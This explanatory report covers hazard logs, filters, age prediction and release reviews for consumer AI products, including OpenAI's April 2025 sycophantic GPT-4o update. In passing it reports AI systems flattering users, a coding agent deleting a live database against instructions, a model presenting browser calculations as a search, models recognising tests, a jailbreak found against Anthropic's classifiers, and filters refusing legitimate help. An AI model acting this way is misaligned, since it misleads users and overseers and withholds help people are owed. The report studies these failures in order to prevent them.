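Engineers often record how they handle each hazard in a hazard log, a table with one row per hazard. A row stays open until somebody has tested the safeguard and decided whether to accept the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguard in place. One row for the talking bear might read as follows, again with invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The bear tells a child that medicine is sweets |
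| Cause | The child calls pills "sweeties", and neither the model nor the filter detects what she means |
| Severity | 9 out of 10 |
| Owner | The head of software, by name |
| Safeguard | When a child asks about eating something, the bear plays a recording, "Ask a grown-up before you taste it", and the question never reaches the model |
| Test | 600 recordings of children asking about pills in their own words |
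| Result | The recording played 594 times |
| Residual risk | Not accepted |

Before looking at the result, the team should check whether the safeguard creates a new hazard, a risk ISO/IEC warn about. This one does, because the bear would also tell a child who says "I ate the sweeties in Mummy's bag" to ask before tasting, when she needs an adult at once. The team therefore adds recordings of children who have already swallowed something, and checks that the bear still meets the emergency requirement from the team's STPA.

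The residual risk was not accepted because about one child every two days would still hear that pills are sweets, which is too many for an injury rated 9. This estimate comes from the fault tree for this hazard, in which fifty children a day would hear it if the filter missed every such reply, and from tests in which the safeguard failed 1 per cent of the time. The real figure could be higher, because the phrases that the safeguard misses may be the ones the model most often gets wrong. If the six failures were questions like "Can Teddy have the red ones?", the team could train the software to handle those six phrases, but other children will word the question differently.

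The team then returns to the first measure in the order and removes free conversation. The bear now plays stories that an editor has checked, and the child picks one by voice. This removes the hazard because no sentence from the model reaches a child, but the company also loses the feature it most wanted to advertise.

### What followed when Character.AI removed a feature

Character.AI, an app with millions of user-created chatbot characters, made a similar choice for its younger users. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the company would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November 2025. Teenagers would keep other features, including Stories.

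The restriction depended on the company knowing who was under 18. Child-safety advocates praised it, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) noted questions about how the company would check ages. Until then, users had just typed in a date of birth, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's website for schools. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the app, describes enforcement of age limits as weak and cites anecdotal reports that young people still got in. Some of that evidence may date from before the restriction, so it can't show how many teenagers got past it.

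Namvarpour and colleagues found posts by teenagers who felt that age restrictions had taken away a way of coping. These teenagers wanted narrower limits, advance notice and something to use instead. The posts can't show how common this feeling was, because the researchers searched for signs of attachment and overuse, and used a language model to identify writers who were likely to be teenagers.

No published study appears to measure whether the restriction reduced harm. Researchers would have to follow teenagers for some months before and after such a change and ask what they turned to instead, since those who lose one companion app may move to another with fewer safeguards.

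Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The court filings don't support the conclusion that a company can't afford to turn teenagers away. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays that computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month.

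The bankruptcy revealed a weakness in the restriction. Forty attorneys general told the court that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Unlike a toy maker that leaves a sharp part out of every toy it sells, a company that switches off a software feature can switch it on again, and so can the next owner.

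In December Character.ai chose a buyer for its app, and the court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), no accounts of under-18 users will transfer. This protects teenagers the company has identified as under 18, but the account of a fourteen-year-old who passed as an adult would presumably still transfer.

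### Filters and their false alarms

A maker that keeps open-ended conversation in its product needs safeguards. The usual safeguard is a filter, which is separate software that scores the user's message, the model's reply or both, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous replies but also blocks more harmless ones.

Some of the best public figures come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that the company trained on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop Claude from helping people make weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added such safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

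According to Anthropic, the original version of Constitutional Classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. The company paid people to try to break it, and they found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on many forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that resists attacks better and refuses 0.05 per cent of real traffic. It also needs a fortieth of the computing power of a baseline filter, but that baseline was not the original version, so the reduction can't be applied to the 23.7 per cent figure.

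These results are good, but few people have an innocent reason to ask about the subject tested. Thousands of parents ask how many tablets a child may take, and a filter for household dangers would have to allow those questions from parents but block them from a four-year-old. It would probably raise false alarms at a much higher rate.

### Why three filters can be little better than one

A filter doesn't have to be perfect if there are others behind it. Suppose a product has three filters and each misses 10 per cent of dangerous replies. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000 dangerous replies, will get past all three and reach the user.

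Now suppose the developers trained all three filters on text by adults. As a result, all three miss the same 2 per cent of dangerous replies, the ones in small children's words. Each filter still misses 10 per cent overall, but those 200 of the 10,000 replies now get past all three. Independent failures among the other 9,800 add about five more, for a total of about 205, some twenty times as many as before.

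If each of three filters misses 10 per cent of dangerous replies, a company that tests them separately can't tell whether they tend to miss the same ones. It has to run all three on the same dangerous replies and count how often they fail together. Shared weaknesses are likely when the filters come from one supplier or run on the same general-purpose model as the product.

A fourth filter with the same weakness would still let the 200 through. A safeguard that also misses 10 per cent, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the 205 to about 20. The bear could, for example, talk only while a parent's phone is in the same room. That rule doesn't depend on recognising words, so it would fail for different reasons, such as the parent being asleep.

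### Guessing who is under 18

Many safeguards apply only to minors, so the product has to establish which users are minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to The Decoder, the signals include the times of day the person uses ChatGPT, how long the account has been active and the age given at sign-up. If the system classifies the user as probably a minor, ChatGPT blocks sexual roleplay, graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and content about extreme beauty standards, among other things.

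The age estimate can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT normally for a year may get the teenage version. OpenAI then sends an email and a prompt to verify the user's age, and lifts the restrictions if the check confirms that the user is 18 or older. Users can verify their age by taking a selfie, among other ways. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had ended up in teen mode and worried about their privacy if they had to prove their age.

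The public evidence about the system's accuracy is mostly anecdotal. Complaints show that it misclassifies adults, but not how often. They are also unlikely to reveal the more dangerous mistake, because a fifteen-year-old misclassified as an adult has no reason to complain.

Invented figures show how the two mistakes trade off. Out of a million accounts, 100,000 belong to teenagers.

| Setting | Teenagers detected | Adults wrongly flagged | Teenagers missed | Adults in teen mode |
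|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Lenient | 70% | 1% | 30,000 | 9,000 |

Under the cautious setting, a third of the people in teen mode are adults, while the lenient setting lets three times as many teenagers use the adult version. To measure a real system's errors, a company could recruit volunteers whose ages it has verified, run the system on their accounts and publish both error rates.

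Estimating the account holder's age is also of little use on a shared device. A kitchen speaker may belong to a forty-year-old while a seven-year-old asks most of the questions. The bear's maker doesn't need an estimate, because it sells to families with small children and can treat every voice as a three-year-old's.

### Responding to people in distress

A good answer helps a person in crisis more than a blocked one. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI retrained its default model, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, to recognise distress, calm the conversation and encourage people to seek help. The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions.

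OpenAI estimates that, in real use, the new model's replies fell short of the company's rules 65 per cent less often than those of the August version of GPT-5 in conversations about severe mental illness and in those about suicide and self-harm. In conversations about emotional reliance, they did so about 80 per cent less often. Clinicians also compared the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations, and found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm and 42 per cent fewer about emotional reliance.

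The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of the answers. With that much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two models would mean little, but halving the number of bad answers is probably a real improvement. These figures, like those from other tests of output, don't measure whether anyone came to less harm.

Detecting distress produces many false alarms because distress is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages, or 100 in a million, contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector finds 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary messages. For every million messages, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about eleven in twelve of its alarms will be wrong.

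How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after one. A small banner with a helpline number takes a second of an ordinary user's attention, so the company can tolerate many mistakes. Ending the conversation or contacting a relative would need a far more accurate detector, or a person who reads the conversation first.

Some warning signs appear only across several conversations. A user might say on Monday that life no longer seems worth the trouble, then ask an ordinary-looking question about a medicine on Thursday. To address this, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

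In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and 52 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so a reader can't tell how many unsafe responses remain. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT treat a user as suicidal when they had said nothing to suggest it. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

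In an outside test of Claude's crisis routing, Common Sense Media (2026) used accounts that represented teenagers, although Claude is meant for adults. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered a way to call or text 988, the American crisis line, from within the conversation, and it kept doing so when they objected or changed the subject. It did worse outside emergencies, often misjudging whether to give information, listen or refer the user to someone else. Common Sense Media concluded that teenagers should not use Claude for emotional support.

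### Turning a hazard analysis into limits on an agent

When an AI agent acts through tools, its makers can use separate software to block prohibited commands. These limits don't depend on the model following its instructions, which the coding agent failed to do when it deleted a live database.

Knowing which commands to refuse is difficult, but a hazard analysis can help. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change an event and send an email. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though nobody has attacked it and each tool has worked as intended.

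The team adapts STPA to get from this hazard to a rule that software can enforce:

1. List the people the agent affects, including those who never use it. Here they are the user and everyone invited to a meeting.
2. Ask what each of them values, and turn that into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The guests value prompt news, so a late notice is one too.
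3. Find behaviour that could cause the loss, such as an email that contains details of another event.
4. Write a requirement: emails must leave out private information unless the user has authorised it.
5. Restate the requirement in terms of data and tools: the details of an event are private to everyone who isn't attending it, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient.

A computer can check the last version if every piece of data carries a label such as "private" or "public". Each time the agent tries to use a tool, a program outside the model would check the attempt against four lists. The blocklist contains forbidden actions, such as putting private data into an email, and the "mustlist" contains required ones, such as notifying every guest after a change. The allowlist contains routine actions that don't require asking the user, and the fourth list contains actions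 that need the user's confirmation. The fourth list should be short, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

Doshi and colleagues argue that a filter based on another AI model can't provide the same assurance, since it might not detect that an appointment's title reveals an illness. They tested their rules with a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule a meeting and tell the guests.

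That search covered a simplified description of the agent, and the team had not yet built the program that would check a real agent's commands. The guarantee also depends on the labels, so if the calendar marks the appointment "public", the rule will let it through. The method suits narrow agents best, because it is hard to write exact requirements for an agent that can do anything. It offers little protection against a companion app's most typical hazards, because the app can make a lonely user feel guilty without using any tool.

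### Safeguards that block help

Critics object that safeguards also keep people from help they need, and the cases in this section partly support them. Teenagers lost conversations that some had used to cope, and adults had to prove their age to regain the access they had before. Blunt filters can do more harm. The bear's filter blocked a child's report of a swallowed battery, and a filter that blocks all talk of suicide will turn away a father who wants to know what to say to his son.

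Developers reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be a refusal. OpenAI trains its models to decline the dangerous part of a request and answer the rest as far as they safely can, an approach it calls safe completion. Anthropic works with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should discuss self-harm, so that it doesn't simply refuse to engage. The father could then get advice on how to listen and a number to call, with no details about methods.

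This reply is fairly convincing for trained responses. The newer models described above became safer in sensitive conversations, and OpenAI's check found no loss of quality in everyday ones. But the people most likely to get worse responses are those whose messages resemble a crisis without being one, such as a nurse, a novelist or someone recently bereaved, and worse responses to them would hardly change an average over everyday users. Common Sense Media's finding that Claude often misjudges its role also suggests that these cases are still difficult.

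The reply doesn't apply to age restrictions or the removal of a feature, which work by denying access, so the maker has to compare the harm they prevent with the harm they cause. Ending open-ended chat for minors seems defensible when the possible harm is a child's death and the company can't show that its safeguards work, even though nobody has measured the benefit. The company can still reduce the harm to these users by giving notice, letting them save their conversations and telling them where else to find support.

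A maker can also treat blocked help as a separate hazard. The bear's log would then have a row for "The filter stops a child's call for help", with an owner, a severity of 10 and a test. Anyone who tightened the filter would have to replay the recordings of children in trouble and check that every one gets an answer.

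## How is a release decided, and why did OpenAI's review of GPT-4o fail?

Once every row of a hazard log has a test result, somebody has to decide whether to release the product. That decision and the checks behind it make up a release review. AI companies hold these reviews far more often than kettle makers do, because they may replace the model in a product several times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI approved an update that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days and then published an unusually frank account of the mistake.

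### The parts of a release review

A review starts with evidence from test results, red-team reports and the hazard log. The company also needs to decide in advance which results would stop the launch. Suppose the maker of the talking bear writes in March that it won't sell a bear that misses more than one emergency in a hundred. In November the bear misses two in a hundred, and shops have already ordered 20,000 for Christmas. To sell it, someone at the company would have to openly break the written rule, whereas if there were no rule, staff would probably start to see two misses in a hundred as a good result.

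A blocking test is one that can stop a launch. It has little force if the head of sales can overrule the person who enforces it.

If the product passes, the company can run an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small random group of users, leaves everyone else on the old one and compares the two. It then begins a staged rollout, perhaps to 1 per cent of users, then 10, then everyone, pausing long enough between stages for problems to surface. The company keeps the old version ready and watches for signs that it should switch back. Switching back can take a day, whereas a kettle maker has to get its kettles back from customers' homes.

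OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own review at the time, which drew on four main kinds of evidence:

- Offline evaluations, or fixed sets of test questions, covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length, which staff called a "vibe check".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch. They dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. Tests for deception and invented facts mainly tracked progress.
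- A/B tests compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used each version.

None of the blocking tests covered a chatbot that harms a well-meaning user by agreeing with them.

### The update of April 2025

The update combined several changes to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One change added a reward in post-training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

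The offline tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful. One, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

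The expert testers were less happy, but accounts differ on how clearly they said so. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH praised users too much and did too much to prolong conversations. The team even set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI went ahead despite a hazard its own staff had identified, which is a worse mistake than discounting vague unease.

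Both accounts agree on the outcome. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, it had good figures from users, and it launched.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
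| Friday 2 May | Published its longer account |

The rollout was too quick to work as a safeguard. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company's two days of monitoring came only after the rollout was complete. Complaints began immediately. The chatbot told one user that a mock proposal for a soggy cereal café "has potential".

OpenAI quickly restored the old version, which reduced the hazard but did not remove it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. If the company had gone back further, it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

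GPT-4o stayed available in ChatGPT until February 2026. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI removed it. OpenAI had planned to retire it in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. Being ready to withdraw a model therefore depends partly on timing, because withdrawal gets harder once people have grown attached to it.

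### Why approval outweighed the warning

OpenAI had known about the hazard of sycophancy for some time. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o, and researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

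Some of the concern dated back to 2020, when OpenAI staff argued over whether Replika, a companion app, should keep using the company's technology, because distressed users had come to depend on it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Staff had therefore identified the hazard in the narrow sense, but sycophancy had no equivalent of a hazard log entry with a test, a threshold and a named owner, so no test result for sycophancy could stop the launch.

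The user trial couldn't make up for the missing test, because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also one of the trial's measures.

Trials of this kind also detect popularity much more easily than rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15 per cent of its users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. In a hypothetical trial with 100,000 people on each version, a rise from 50 to 51 per cent in the share who come back daily would be easy to distinguish from chance. But each group would have only about 150 emotionally attached users. If the chatbot responded badly to 15 of them on the old version and 22 on the new one, the problem may have grown by about half, but chance could easily produce that gap.

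Whether users came back each day was a doubtful measure of success in any case. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more, but it was a reason not to treat every extra visit as a sign of success.

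OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test seems a more basic mistake than its decision to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' vibe checks. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks that decision was the biggest mistake. This is partly right, but testers can dislike a new version for many reasons, and a company that held back every version that made testers uneasy would release very little. A sycophancy test would have turned the testers' impression into a number they could compare with the other results. Such a test was also feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

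### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised a number of changes. These are the main ones that concern release reviews:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process.
- It would give expert testers' impressions more weight in the final decision.
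- In some cases, it would offer an early version to users who volunteered to try it.
- It would improve its offline tests and its A/B tests.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI added the sycophancy tests within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5's better test score may partly reflect that it had learned to satisfy the scorer. The fall in real conversations is more reassuring, although it could also be overstated if the scorer used to measure it missed the same kinds of sycophancy.

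The addendum for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, contains no sycophancy result, and the cards for GPT-5.6, from July and August 2026, have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well still run these tests, but that is hard to check from the documents, which don't show how the newer models did.

OpenAI kept another commitment, made in October 2025, to test every new model for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes both tests as part of the review before release. On these deliberately difficult conversations, GPT-5.1 Instant gave a larger share of rule-breaking answers than the model it replaced. The share rose from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent on emotional reliance and from 5.6 to 11.7 per cent on mental health. OpenAI called both declines in performance slight, released the model and said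 that it would investigate further.

Something similar happened in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that month's ChatGPT update, reports simulated conversations with vulnerable users. In those about self-harm, 9.9 per cent of the new main model's replies broke the rules, compared with 3.3 per cent of its predecessor's. OpenAI found no increase in bad replies during a trial with real users. It launched the update and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

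Neither decision was as careless as the one in April 2025. In both trials, OpenAI looked for bad answers as well as popular ones, which was the most obvious improvement to make after the GPT-4o case. GPT-5.1 Instant was still much safer on these tests than the version of GPT-5 in use the previous August. The 2026 update also made far fewer factual errors and handled eating disorders better with teenagers, so withholding it would have had downsides for users too.

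A trial that finds no increase is still weak evidence against a clear decline on a harder test. OpenAI warns that such trials have wide margins of error because these conversations are rare and the trials are small. The GPT-5.1 addendum gives no score that would have stopped the launch. Without a published threshold or an example of OpenAI stopping a launch over such a result, outsiders can confirm that these tests inform the decision, but not that a poor result can block a launch.

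OpenAI now describes some tests that can block deployment, though for a different kind of hazard. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, the model had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI made it widely available to its own staff as a coding agent. OpenAI took these precautions because of the model's hacking abilities.

Anthropic's published record suggests that even when a test is available early, a worse result on a consumer hazard doesn't automatically stop a release. Like OpenAI, Anthropic seems to weigh the result and repair the problem. Its safety framework deals mainly with very large harms, and the company handled the June 2026 decline in how well Claude discussed self-harm largely by changing standing instructions.

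OpenAI's record on its other promises is mixed. Its communication has clearly improved: *Deployment safety*, a web page that collects its system cards, lists separate documents for quite small updates, including one to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026. The GPT-5.1 addendum mentions A/B tests but no early version for volunteers, though OpenAI had promised one only for some launches. Outsiders cannot judge whether expert testers now have more influence.

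The commercial pressure remains. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5 per cent rise in daily users by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI describes as more conversational, came out the following month. There is no evidence that the memo influenced that release, but a reviewer who wanted to delay a likeable model would have had to argue against a company target.

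### What the lawsuits add

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and reporters at The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update alone can't explain most of these cases, because it was live for only a few days.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has since brought a number of such cases together in one proceeding, and that the families' lawyers told the court they intended to file more. The families' claims that ChatGPT contributed to these deaths are allegations. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in a case about a teenager and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. The company asks the public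 to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances.

Some of the relevant evidence on pre-release testing is already public. In an account published in May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that staff had discussed sycophancy and that no launch test measured it. Whether that amounts to negligence is a legal question, and the answer may vary by case. The account might make companies more cautious about publishing similar ones, which would be a loss because other developers can learn more from it than from most system cards.

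### Do some hazards appear only in real use?

OpenAI defends releasing models before it fully understands them by saying that tests "won't catch everything". People use a chatbot in ways its developer didn't plan for, and their habits change as the chatbot changes. The company says it had not seen much use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice until about a year before the April update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the resulting policy, "iterative deployment", as starting conservatively and improving with what the company learns from real use.

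One objection is that this makes users the test subjects. Volunteers in a drug trial know about it, have agreed to it and can leave, and doctors set rules beforehand for stopping it. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. The people most at risk may also be the least likely to report a problem, because someone who believes the chatbot's praise has no reason to complain. OpenAI's investigators weren't searching conversations for signs of distress at the time either.

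The GPT-4o case is a poor example for OpenAI's side, because the company's own testers had noticed that something was wrong before the launch. Emotional dependence that develops over months is a better example, since no laboratory test lasts that long. For hazards like that, some learning from real users is probably unavoidable, and the argument is about whether people know they are taking part in a trial, whether the company measures harm as well as popularity, and which result ends the trial.

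Staged access helps only if the first users resemble the people at risk. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). An organisation that uses the model for spreadsheets is unlikely to discover how it responds to a lonely teenager.

### Replaying old conversations

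OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer method that reduces how much a developer has to learn from live users. The company takes recent conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improving models, and removes identifying details. It then deletes the old model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement that is never sent to a person, and uses another model to grade the result.

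Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the replay method on about 1.3 million conversations and several releases. They checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. In 13 cases, the rate of some banned content later changed by half or more. The replays had correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. Models took the replays for tests about as rarely as they did real conversations, but they recognised many conventional tests almost every time.

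The forecasts of exact rates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for how often the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. The forecast from the replays was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix.

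Replays would very likely have produced plenty of flattery in April 2025, since users noticed it almost at once, but somebody would still have had to look for it. They are much less useful for rare dangers. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, which could still mean 5,000 bad replies a day in a product that handles a billion messages daily. The method also generates only the next reply, so it can't show how a month of nightly praise from a chatbot affects someone.

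The bear's maker has no old conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative forecasts from a public collection of chats, though such a collection probably contains little from three-year-olds. The company could instead write down which answers would end a trial, lend the bear to thirty families who know it is a trial, have a parent in the room, and read every transcript. A trial with thirty families wouldn't reveal a fault that affects one child in a thousand, so the company would still need to monitor the first bears sold closely and be able to switch off conversation remotely.

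## What must makers and sellers do before an AI product goes on sale?

A company that sets its own launch rules can also relax them, and the bear's maker will be tempted to when shops are waiting for 20,000 bears. Legislators can require companies to look for hazards before they sell anything, courts can make them pay damages after somebody is hurt, and retailers can refuse to stock their products. The European Union imposes the most detailed duties, but several do not apply until 2027 or later. American federal law does little to regulate what a product says to its owner, and Amazon, not a regulator, took many AI toys off sale in December 2026.

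### Europe's general rule for consumer goods

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024. It covers consumer goods where no more specific EU safety law deals with the same risk. Companies may sell only safe products, and Article 9 requires a manufacturer to do an internal risk analysis and write technical documentation before a product reaches the market. Article 6 lists what to consider, including the needs of children and other vulnerable users and, where relevant, the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities".

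The maker of the kitchen speaker therefore has to consider wrong answers about cleaning products, and how later updates might change those answers. But the regulation doesn't prescribe a method. The maker could run a full STPA or discuss the hazards for an afternoon, and an official probably won't read the result unless something goes wrong.

The duty applies less clearly to a companion app than to a speaker. The regulation defines a product as an "item" and doesn't mention software in that definition, so a company that sells only an app can more easily argue that it isn't covered.

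### Toys

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), known as the Toy Safety Regulation, covers products designed or intended for play by children under 14. Manufacturers must assess a toy's safety before it is sold. According to the European Parliament's summary, this assessment must include an analysis of chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards. For digitally connected toys, it should also take account of risks to mental health "where appropriate".

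That phrase gives a toy company a legal reason to ask whether a child feels guilty when she says goodbye to her bear. But Bureau Veritas, a testing company, points out that the new requirements apply only to toys that enter the market from 1 August 2030. Toys that enter earlier and meet the old rules can stay on sale indefinitely.

Until then, a directive from 2009 applies. It requires a hazard analysis covering the same seven kinds of hazard, though this requirement does not mention mental health. It also has a general rule that a toy must not endanger children when they use it in a foreseeable way. A toy bear that tells a child that pills are sweets arguably breaks that rule, even though no specific requirement covers conversation.

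The 2025 regulation keeps a similar general rule but adds no specific requirements for AI hazards, because the EU's AI Act covers those. An EU cybersecurity law also applies to connected toys that speak or film. It requires an outside assessment unless the maker has applied certain standards or certification schemes. That assessment could reveal that strangers can access a child's recordings, but not that the toy bear gives bad advice about berries.

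The maker must also complete a conformity assessment, a procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements. The maker can carry out the procedure itself or have somebody else do it, according to the article reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of economic operators*. For example, a toy company can usually assess its own toy if it follows official European standards that cover every requirement. Otherwise, an independent body has to examine the toy.

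### Which products the AI Act covers

Article 9 of the AI Act contains Europe's most exact duty to look for hazards. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, whose providers must do the following throughout the system's life:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
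3. Evaluate further risks that come to light through monitoring after sale.
4. Adopt measures against the identified risks, starting with design, until the residual risk is acceptable.

Before sale, providers must also test the system against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18. These duties would make much of a careful, voluntary release review a legal requirement.

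Most consumer chatbots, however, are outside Article 9. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring, education or credit scoring, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU safety laws. An ordinary companion app normally fits neither description. Its maker must tell users that they are dealing with AI and avoid the practices that the Act bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities among those practices, and both bans took effect in February 2025. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could apply to a companion app that frightens a child into staying, but it doesn't require the company to look for that behaviour before release.

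Talking toys are harder to classify. A toy with an AI safety component is high-risk if the toy requires an outside assessment, and the maker can't avoid that status by following standards that let it do its own assessment. The bear's filter could well be a safety component, since it is meant to block dangerous replies. The model that writes the replies less clearly qualifies, although it creates the hazard.

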